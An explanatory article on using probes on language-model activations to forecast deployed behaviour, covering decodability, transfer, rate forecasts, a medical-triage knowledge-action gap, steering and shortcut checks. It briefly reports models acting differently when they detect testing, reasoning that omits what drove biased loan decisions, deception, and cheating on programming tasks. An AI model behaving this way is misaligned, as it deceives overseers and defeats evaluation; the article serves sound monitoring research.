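# Can Probes on a Model's Internal Representations Predict Its Behaviour in Deployment?

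## What a probe reads and what predicting behaviour means

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of an AI model, the lists of numbers that the model computes between its input and its output. Training a probe doesn't change the model. Researchers train probes to find out whether some information, such as the language of a text or the truth of a statement, is present at a given point in the computation. Google DeepMind also now runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them.

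Forecasting is a more ambitious use. A developer or an auditor takes probe readings before a model's release to infer how it will behave once people rely on it, for instance whether it will treat loan applicants unequally or cheat on a programming task. Some researchers ask whether behaviour can also be forecast from representational similarity, a family of measures that compare the geometry of activations between models or between inputs. Whether these methods work depends a good deal on what "predict" means, and the word has several meanings in published results.

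### Why look inside at all

People usually learn how a model behaves by running it and looking at the output, but this can miss rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it would occur about a thousand times a day in a model that handles a billion queries daily.

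Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer (the chain of thought), and an auditor can read it. That helps only if the reasoning mentions what drove the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers, varied one attribute of each application at a time, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited the attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications. When the decision differed between versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had swayed. In 55.4% of them,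 the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it. An auditor with access to the full reasoning would need something beyond the text only for that 11.8%.

A model may also act differently when it can tell that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this can raise or lower the measured risk.

Probes address some of these worries better than others. Running a probe on a thousand test inputs still covers only those inputs, and activations recorded during a test may differ from those in deployment. But a probe gives every input a graded score, including inputs on which nothing went wrong, and it may pick up information that the written reasoning omits. It also needs little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. The best probes of Kramár and colleagues matched language-model classifiers with less than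 a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. No layer starts afresh: as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lays out, each one computes something and adds the result to the list it received. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention brings in material from the lists of earlier tokens. The other component, a small feed-forward network usually abbreviated to MLP, works on the current token alone. Writing h for the list at one token, a layer does this:

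- a = h + attention(h and the lists of all earlier tokens)
- new h = a + MLP(a)

After the last layer, the model turns the final list into one score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the value of h at one layer for one token. Papers also call it a hidden state or an internal representation. Attention draws on all earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a loan application can carry information from the whole application. The model computes this activation before it writes any of its decision, so a probe could use it to forecast that decision.

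### Training a linear probe

Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image classifiers to see how well that layer's activations alone could identify what a picture showed. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer probed.

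Probes can do better on later layers because those layers put the information in a more usable form, even though a layer can only pass on or lose information about the picture, never add any. A weighted sum can identify a lion from the later layers but not from raw pixels. So a linear probe measures whether information is present in a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio also found that passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score need not reflect anything the network has learned.

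For a language model the recipe runs as follows. Collect texts and label each one 1 or 0 according to whether it has the property of interest. Run each text through the model and store the activation h at one fixed layer, often near the middle. Then look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

score = w·h + b

comes out high for the texts labelled 1 and low for the rest. The term w·h means: multiply each number in h by its own weight and add up the products. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes. Last, choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. A text has many tokens and therefore many activations, so the builder must also decide whether to average over them or take only the last.

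A simpler way to get w is to subtract the average activation of the 0 texts from the average activation of the 1 texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) test this method alongside logistic regression in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose each activation held two numbers instead of thousands, and we had six customer messages, three of them complaints.

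| Message | Complaint? | h | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | (4, 1) | 5.5 |
| B | yes | (3, 2) | 2.5 |
| C | yes | (2, 3) | −0.5 |
| D | no | (0, 4) | −5.5 |
| E | no | (1, 4) | −3.5 |
| F | no | (2, 1) | 1.5 |

The complaints average (3, 2) and the other messages (1, 3), so w = (2, −1). Setting b = −1.5 makes the score zero halfway between the two averages. Message A then scores 2×4 − 1×1 − 1.5 = 5.5.

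With the threshold at 0, the probe flags A, B and F. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 2/3. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1/3. With the threshold at −1, the probe also flags C, and its sensitivity rises to 1. With the threshold at 2, it no longer flags F, and its false-positive rate falls to 0, but it misses C again.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures performance without a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The toy data contain nine pairs of a complaint and a non-complaint, and the probe misranks only the pair C and F, which gives 8/9, or 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not show where to set the threshold. The toy result also makes the probe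 look better than it should, because the probe was tested on the same six messages used to set its weights. A proper test uses texts that were kept out of training.

Two other tools often appear alongside probes. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the output changes. In the toy example, adding w to the average non-complaint (1, 3) gives the average complaint (3, 2), and Bajwa and Poesio set their steering strength by the same rule. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, few of them active at once. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies an SAE with 16,384 features, each with its own direction, to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The two tools can be used together. Researchers at Anthropic found an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in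 Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model produced output about the bridge.

### Four claims that go by the name of prediction

When someone reports that a probe predicts something, the report may amount to any of these:

1. Decodability: a probe can recover the information from the activations.
2. Prediction on familiar inputs: the reading on an input shows what the model then does on that input, for inputs like those the probe trained on.
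3. Transfer: the reading still shows what the model does when the inputs are unlike the training set.
4. Rate forecast: the readings show how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

Decodability is the easiest to establish, but claims about it can easily be too loose. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that such a claim has no definite meaning until it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Their example is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62–75% accuracy. When only the label was changed, to whether the stone belonged to the current player or the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

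Information that a probe can decode may have no bearing on the model's output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing, on trials where the model had just answered wrongly. Whenever the probe recovered the correct answer on those trials, its reading would have been wrong as a prediction of the model's answer. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering. But a probe can predict an output even if what it reads doesn't cause that output, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it.

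To support prediction on familiar inputs, the labels have to come from the model's own behaviour. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, the label on each programming task was whether the model's first attempt passed the unit tests. The probe used only the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. It reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, but prompt length alone reached 0.657, so passes can be partly distinguished from failures without activations. A model that samples its output can act differently on two runs of the same input, in which case the probe has to predict a probability. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, estimate this probability by running each prompt ten times. They note that forecasts for single inputs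 are useful because they can guide decisions on individual queries, such as whether to abstain, flag the case or pass it to a person.

Good probe results shrink most often when the probes are tested on data unlike their training data. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on texts like those in their training set. On a new test built much like the training data, four of the five probes stayed above 0.95, but on another, where characters in a role-play had a motive to lie, the best probe scored 0.706. These scores are for recognising deception in replies that the dataset supplied, and forecasting the model's own lies would be a harder test. Kramár and colleagues also found poor transfer in a production setting, where probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

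A rate forecast, by contrast, predicts how often a behaviour will occur, in stated units, and can be checked on a set date. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives an example that uses no probe. At OpenAI, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. After release, they counted again in live traffic. The forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of cheating that they expected 1.7 times per 100,000 turns but that occurred 35.2 times. A method can rank individual cases well and still forecast the rate badly, and it can forecast the rate accurately without identifying which cases will involve misbehaviour.

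A hypothetical case shows how some of the four claims can be true when others are false. A bank wants a model to approve or reject loan applications, and an auditor is worried that applicants' religion might affect the decisions. She assembles 10,000 application forms, half of which contain a sentence naming a minority congregation. A probe on a middle layer distinguishes the two halves with an AUROC of 0.99, so religion is decodable from that layer.

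She then runs the model twice on each of the 5,000 forms that name a congregation, once as written and once with the sentence deleted. In 200 cases, the model rejects the applicant with the sentence and approves without it, which is the behaviour she cares about. The probe doesn't help her find these cases, because it gives high scores to all 5,000 forms and ranks the 200 no higher than the other 4,800, an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC over all 10,000 forms would be about 0.75, but only because a form without the sentence cannot be among the 200. A careless researcher could report the 0.75 as evidence that the probe predicts the behaviour.

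Suppose she trains a second probe with the 200 reversals as its positive cases, and it scores 0.90 on held-out forms from the same collection. This shows that the probe can predict behaviour on familiar inputs. After launch, however, applications arrive as letters, and in many of them the only sign of a congregation is the name of a school or a charity. The second probe's score drops to 0.6, so its predictions have failed to transfer to the new inputs.

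The predicted rate is wrong for a separate reason: the sentence appears far more often in the test set than in real applications. The auditor put it in half of her 10,000 forms and found 200 reversals, which is 2% of all the forms and 4% of those with the sentence. Among real applicants, perhaps one in fifty mentions a congregation. If 4% of those still lose the loan over it, the true rate is 8 in 10,000, and a forecast from her test set is 25 times too high.

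## Choosing what the probe predicts: the right answer or the model's own answer

Each text used to train a probe needs a label, and the choice of label determines what the probe can predict. In work on model errors, the label is usually either the right answer, taken from an expert or an answer key, or what the model did with the text. The two labels differ only where the model makes mistakes, and those mistakes are what a forecast of behaviour is supposed to find.

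### Hazards that a probe found and the model missed

A study of medical triage shows how much the right answer and the model's own answer can differ. For *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues assembled 400 short patient vignettes. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 described a hazard, such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were de-identified messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians settled the label of every case, giving 144 hazards and 256 benign cases.

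The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. It received each vignette with an instruction to act as a triage assistant and replied in free text. A program searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day" and counted a match as a flag. By this count, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%. It also flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases, a false-positive rate of 16%.

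Basu and colleagues then averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each vignette, trained a logistic-regression probe at each of the 28 layers, and tested each probe on held-out cases. The best probe, at layer 23, separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They call the difference between this result and the model's replies a knowledge-action gap.

The probe's label was the physicians' verdict, so 0.982 measures how well the activations predict what the physicians decided. Training did not connect the probe to the model's replies. Even a perfect hazard detector would predict those replies poorly, with an AUROC of 0.68. Of the 105 cases that the model flagged, 62% were hazards, and of the 295 that it did not flag, 73% were benign. The detector's score takes only two values, so its AUROC is the average of these two percentages.

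Basu and colleagues also tested how well activations separate the hazards the model caught from those it missed. They took the average activation for the 65 caught hazards, subtracted the average for the 79 missed ones, and scored every hazard along the resulting direction. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.738 to 0.887). This is the relevant figure for forecasting behaviour, but it is probably too high. The paper describes cross-validation for the hazard probes but not for this direction, and a direction fitted to 144 cases in 3,584 dimensions will partly separate those cases even if the labels are random. The labels are also noisy, because each rests on a single reply, sampled at a setting that leaves a good deal of randomness.

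### Four attempts to correct the misses

If the activations contain the hazard information, it might be possible to get the model to include it in the reply. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. Before any concepts were adjusted, it caught 51 of the 144 hazards. The other three methods changed Qwen's activations while it ran. One set the 20 SAE features most associated with hazards to their typical levels in caught cases. The last two were nearly the same, and each added the direction from missed to caught hazards to the last token's activation, one layer apart.

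| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning off hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Setting SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Adding the direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Adding the direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
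| Adding the direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Adding the direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

In Steerling-8B, the best setting for the hazard concepts was oddly to turn them off, and turning off random concepts corrected more misses. These counts cover only the physician-written half. The SAE features changed no outcome even at double strength. Only the caught-minus-missed direction produced a net gain, and only at high strength. At layer 23 and strength 5, it caught a net 10 more hazards while a random direction caught a net 6 fewer, so the direction seems to matter. Even at strength 10, 60 of the 79 missed hazards stayed missed, and the computing budget ran out before the control at that strength. All of these counts cover hazards only, so a change that made the model raise the alarm more often on every kind of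 case would also look like a correction.

### What the 0.98 is made of

Most of the hazards came from the physician-written half, and most of the benign cases came from real messages. Invented vignettes probably differ in style from messages patients typed, so a probe could identify many hazards just by detecting the text's source.

It is possible to work out how much this could contribute. Take a classifier that gives every physician-written text a 1 and every real message a 0. With ties counting as half, it does as follows on the 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case:

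- 132 × 188 = 24,816 pairs set a physician-written hazard against a real benign message. The classifier ranks all of these correctly.
- 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs have both texts from the same source. These are ties, worth 5,616.
- 12 × 68 = 816 pairs set a real hazard against a physician-written benign case. The classifier gets all of these wrong.

The AUROC is (24,816 + 5,616) / 36,864 = 0.826. A classifier that used no medical information would therefore score 0.83, so the probe's 0.982 should be compared with 0.83 rather than 0.5. The direct check would be the AUROC within each half of the data, which Basu and colleagues do not report.

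The same count limits how much the source can explain. An AUROC of 0.982 leaves about 680 misranked pairs. Even if all of them were same-source pairs, the probe would have ranked 94% of the same-source pairs correctly. For the physician-written half alone, the worst case is an AUROC of 0.92, so the probe must be picking up more than the source. The real messages, which are the kind a triage system in use would receive, contain only 12 hazards and so only 2,256 pairs. The AUROC among them could be as low as 0.70 without contradicting the published figure. These limits are approximate because cross-validation scores the cases in five batches.

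The probes may also be relying on vocabulary. The probe at layer 0, the earliest layer, already reached 0.964, and later layers added only 0.018, for a total of 0.982. An average over all tokens at layer 0 reflects little beyond which words the text contains, and a text that mentions an overdose is likely to be a hazard. A classifier trained on word counts would have shown how much of the 0.982 depends on activations.

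The gap between probe and model is also smaller than the 53 percentage points the paper reports, a figure it gets by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which are different quantities. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model 70%. The keyword search also undercounted the model's flags, because many replies gave advice in the third person, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider, while the keyword list was written for phrases like "call your doctor". With a refined list, the model's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, and its missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. A gap remains, because the probe made only 15 errors in total, and even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 90%.

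Basu and colleagues argue that the keyword problem affects steered and unsteered replies equally, so it does not bias the comparison between them. But they also used the keyword labels to build the caught-minus-missed direction. If about half of the "missed" group had raised the alarm using different words, that direction partly separates two ways of phrasing advice.

### Why the output may not follow the representation

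Other researchers have described similar gaps and suggested several causes. One is how seriously a decision-maker takes each kind of error. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) points out that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still recommend different actions, because one minds false alarms more. A model could likewise represent a hazard and not flag it because its training set a high threshold for raising alarms. A high threshold cannot fully explain the gap in Qwen, because no threshold on a score with an AUROC of 0.98 would miss 55% of the hazards and still flag 16% of the benign cases.

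*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can go wrong: it may represent the situation incorrectly, it may prefer a bad outcome, or it may represent the situation and its preferences well enough but fail to turn them into the right action. The experiments use a small grid world in which the best action is always known. A probe trained on the right answer tests only whether the agent represents the situation correctly.

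One objection is that a probe may read only part of a richer representation that governs the action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) replies that if an accurate estimate is easily available and the model's action doesn't make full use of it, the model has still failed to convert information into action. This disagreement matters less for forecasting than for explaining the error, because on either view the probe's reading doesn't determine the model's action.

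The gap can also appear in the text a model writes. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) studied decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out.

Tool use offers a cleaner case, because researchers have trained probes on two different labels. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, made six models answer tasks without tools and labelled each task by whether the model failed. A linear probe on the last token of the input predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 over 2,250 test tasks. Sun and colleagues also include a kind of check that the triage study lacks. They give the AUROC within each difficulty level, and it stays between 0.83 and 0.96, which suggests that the probe learned more than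 how to tell the benchmark's easy tasks from its hard ones.

A probe that predicts whether a model needs a tool is a poor guide to whether the model will use one. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks that most models can solve without tools. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) labels activations with the model's own decision to call a tool or not, and finds that linear probes can predict that decision before the model starts its visible reasoning. A developer who wants to estimate the cost of tool calls needs labels for the model's decision, and one who wants to cut unnecessary calls also needs labels for whether the model needed the tool.

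Sun and colleagues also found a simple way to make the decoded information affect the model's behaviour. Depending on the probe's score, they started the model's reply with a short sentence stating that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Tool calls fell by 38%, and accuracy fell by 1.7%.

### Comparing the probe with the output

A probe trained on the right answer can still help find errors if someone compares its prediction with the model's answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested this on an artificial task. Each prompt contained eight nouns randomly paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens, then a request for the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so a model couldn't answer from memory. For each of 16 open models, they fitted probes on 200 trials, used another 200 to choose the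 layer, and tested the probes on a final 200.

On trials that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the correct word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight words in the prompt. This average covers 14 models because the other two made too few mistakes to measure. The models' internal representations therefore often contained information about the correct word even when the models answered incorrectly, but the probe was also wrong on most of these trials.

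To detect errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues took the probe's confidence and made it negative whenever the probe and the model disagreed. This signed score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher (interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence without the comparison gave no measurable improvement. It is also unclear whether a probe is necessary, because the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the possible answers, did about as well. The signed score's AUROC was 0.025 higher, with an interval that includes zero.

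The same comparison would work on the triage data, and Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor. The model made 119 errors by the original keyword count and the probe made 15, so an alert whenever the two disagreed would have caught at least 104 of the model's errors, with at most 15 false alerts. But a hospital with a classifier this accurate could use it for triage instead of the model, and it is unknown whether the probe would stay accurate on real messages. The comparison also needs the model's output, so it can detect errors but not predict them before the model answers.

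In *Legible Failures*, unlike in the triage study, changing the activations repaired many errors. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered the activation away from the word the model had chosen and towards the word the probe had read. Accuracy rose on all eight models they tested, by 0.168 on average (interval 0.066 to 0.280). The gains ran from 0.007 for Qwen2.5-14B, which already answered 89% of the trials correctly, to 0.43 for Pythia-1.4B. Steering by the same amount in a random direction repaired between 2% and 18% of the failures. In the worst case, steering towards the probe's word left the model with only 64% of the answers it had originally got right.

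Two differences could explain why this worked and the triage corrections mostly did not. Steering used a separate target for each trial, while the triage study used one direction for every patient. The answer was also a single word from a short list, rather than a paragraph of advice as in the triage study. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not test their method on the triage task or claim that it would work there. In a second set of experiments, with the layer and strength fixed in advance, steering recovered at most 19% of the failures on four models outside the Pythia family.

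### Predicting success before the answer starts

Probes that read only the prompt can be trained on the model's own successes and failures. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did this for mathematics and programming questions. One of their datasets contains about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score based on how students did. They also had models attempt each problem repeatedly and recorded the share of correct attempts. The same activations could then be labelled with either how hard the problem is for people or how often the model solves it.

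The table shows how well linear probes ranked the problems by each label. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column is for a classifier that predicts the model's success from the words of the question alone.

| Model | Human difficulty | Model's success rate | Model's success rate, from words alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
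| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is much easier to decode than the model's own difficulty. However, at every reasoning level, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so choosing the label that a probe learns best would give a worse forecast. The two kinds of difficulty also differ more as the model reasons for longer. It writes more on problems that people find hard, including many that it reliably solves.

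Longer reasoning also makes success harder to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be correct. Moving GPT-OSS-20B from low to high reasoning raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought the AUROC back to 0.76. Simple baselines are still worth checking, because for Qwen2.5-1.5B the length of the question predicted success on a single attempt better than the linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 versus 0.68.

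Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each question to one of five model configurations, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, this matched the best configuration's 92% accuracy at 70% lower cost. They did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on code.

Long reasoning may cause trouble partly because the decision hasn't formed when the probe reads the activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) reads activations at four points along the chain of thought in models that choose whether to act or abstain, and finds that the decision forms late in the base model. By the end of the reasoning, however, the activations may contain information copied from the text the model has just written, in which case a probe would add little to reading that text. The test in *Post-Hoc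 Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) avoids this problem by taking the activation at the last token before the reasoning and labelling it with the model's final yes or no.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether the activation a probe uses to forecast an output also helps to produce that output. They had language models finish rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word about eight tokens ahead. But when they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes. The other models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Whether a model uses the activation makes no difference to forecasts on ordinary couplets, but it could matter if something changes the activation at the line break without changing the first line.

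### Forecasting what would happen on other runs

A developer may care more about how stable an answer is, or what it depends on, than about the answer itself. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for both. Each forecaster receives the prompt, reasoning and answer from one run of a reasoning model. One predicts how often the model would give the same answer if it ran again. The other predicts how much less often the model would give that answer if a particular piece of the prompt were missing, which is close to what someone auditing decisions for bias wants to know. The labels come from rerunning the model with the full prompt and with pieces removed.

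On OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, the forecasters did better than two frontier models that read the same runs as text. For the effect of removing a piece of the prompt, the forecaster's rank correlation with the true values was 0.73, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.67 for GPT-5.4. The lead was wider for repeated answers, where the forecaster scored 0.57 and both frontier models scored 0.31. But on a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, Claude predicted repeated answers slightly better than the forecaster, 0.61 to 0.58.

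These forecasters are much larger than a probe. Each is a full copy of the reasoning model with a prediction layer on top, and Levy and colleagues trained the whole copy. When they froze the copy and trained only the added layers, as one would with a probe, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.25 for removed pieces and from 0.57 to 0.48 for repeated answers. A network of the same design trained from random weights reached 0.53 and 0.48. So a small classifier on fixed activations predicted the effect of removing text less well than a network without pretraining. A weak probe result does not necessarily mean that the run holds no information about future behaviour.

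Forecasters also transferred poorly between datasets. A forecaster trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third had a correlation for repeated answers of 0.24 on the Wikipedia claims, 0.12 on mathematical word problems and 0.005 on logic puzzles. Further training on the new dataset raised all three correlations, but the new labels it needs require many more runs of the model.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trains networks to predict the activations of a model's answer from the activations of the prompt, without first choosing which behaviour to predict. The data are 500,000 real chat prompts, each with four answers sampled from Qwen3.5-9B, and the target is the layer 18 activation averaged over all tokens of the answer. Researchers can then apply a probe for any behaviour to the predicted activation before the model starts to answer.

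On new prompts of the same kind, the best of their standard networks explained 87% of the variation in the average answer activation. This fell to 73% on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that elicit unexpected behaviour, and to 68% on a test of following instructions. For WeirdChat, they also trained behaviour probes on activations from real answers, using another model, GPT-6 Luna, to judge which answers showed the behaviour. They then applied these probes to the predicted activations. This worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviours, including self-harm and deception, though some gains were small.

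The high percentages are weaker evidence about behaviour than they seem, because much of an average answer activation probably reflects the topic, which can be inferred from the prompt, while a rare lapse may change the average only slightly. He and Jiralerspong replaced the prompt activations of Qwen3.5-9B with those of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and could still explain 81% of the variation in Qwen3.5-9B's answers. With Qwen3.5-9B's own activations and the same amount of training data, they could explain 86%. Most of what they can predict must therefore come from information that another model also extracts from the prompt. Their networks also overestimated how much answers to the same prompt vary, by a factor of nearly two on WeirdChat, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of a rare answer.

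### When a forecast only tracks difficulty

Using the model's own conduct as the label does not remove the problem found in the triage data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In its example, one agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each attempt and scores it by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Its AUROC within either task is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

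In the benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind a typical AUROC compared attempts at different tasks or by different models. A blind predictor of this kind reached an overall AUROC of 0.945. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, predictors working early in a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Probes on activations were among the methods that performed poorly early on. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents.

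A probe that reads only the prompt can estimate how often a model will fail on a question, but it cannot identify which attempts will fail. That estimate is enough to decide where to send the question or how much compute to use on it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93 within a single task to make stopping bad runs early worthwhile under a fixed budget.

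## Checking what the probe has learned and whether the model uses it

A probe trained on the right label can still score well by relying on a shortcut. It may have learned to detect hard tasks, the source of a text or a few specific words. Held-out data from the same collection won't reveal this because the shortcut works there too. An auditor can run a series of checks for shortcuts, starting with those that take the least work.

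### Comparing the probe with the text

The auditor's easiest check is to train a classifier on the text alone, for instance on word counts, with the same labels and the same split into training and test data. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing to the forecast. The triage study had no such baseline.

Sometimes the text reveals the label. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on pairs of conversations whose opening instructions described the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. A probe that read the instructions could have relied on the word "deceptive", so they probed only the assistant's reply, which was identical in both. The probe could still pick up the word, because attention can carry it forward into the reply's activations. For sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a user's false claim, they included replies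 that agreed with a true claim as 29% of the negative examples. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify those replies.

The text baseline also helps interpret a probe's score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing the score with a stated floor and ceiling, much as neuroscientists compare their models with the part of a neural response that repeats across identical trials. The ceiling matters for any model that samples its output. Suppose a model misbehaves 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. Even a predictor that knew these probabilities exactly would get an AUROC of only 0.80, because the outcome on each prompt is partly random. If a text classifier scores 0.70 on the same data and a probe scores 0.75, the probe has achieved half of the possible improvement over the text classifier.

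### Training the probe on random labels

A flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word occurred. A probe can only get these tags right by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

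A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising. With only 10 hidden units, the network still reached 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probing ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than probing its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

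*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises this score. It describes a probe that got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The problem may be the assumption that activations cannot contain a random label. Activations do contain the word's identity, which is all that determines the label in a control task.

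A bigger limitation for forecasting is that control tasks were designed for properties of words. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If every text appears only once, random labels learned in training don't help on new texts, so the control probe will score near 0.5 no matter how large it is.

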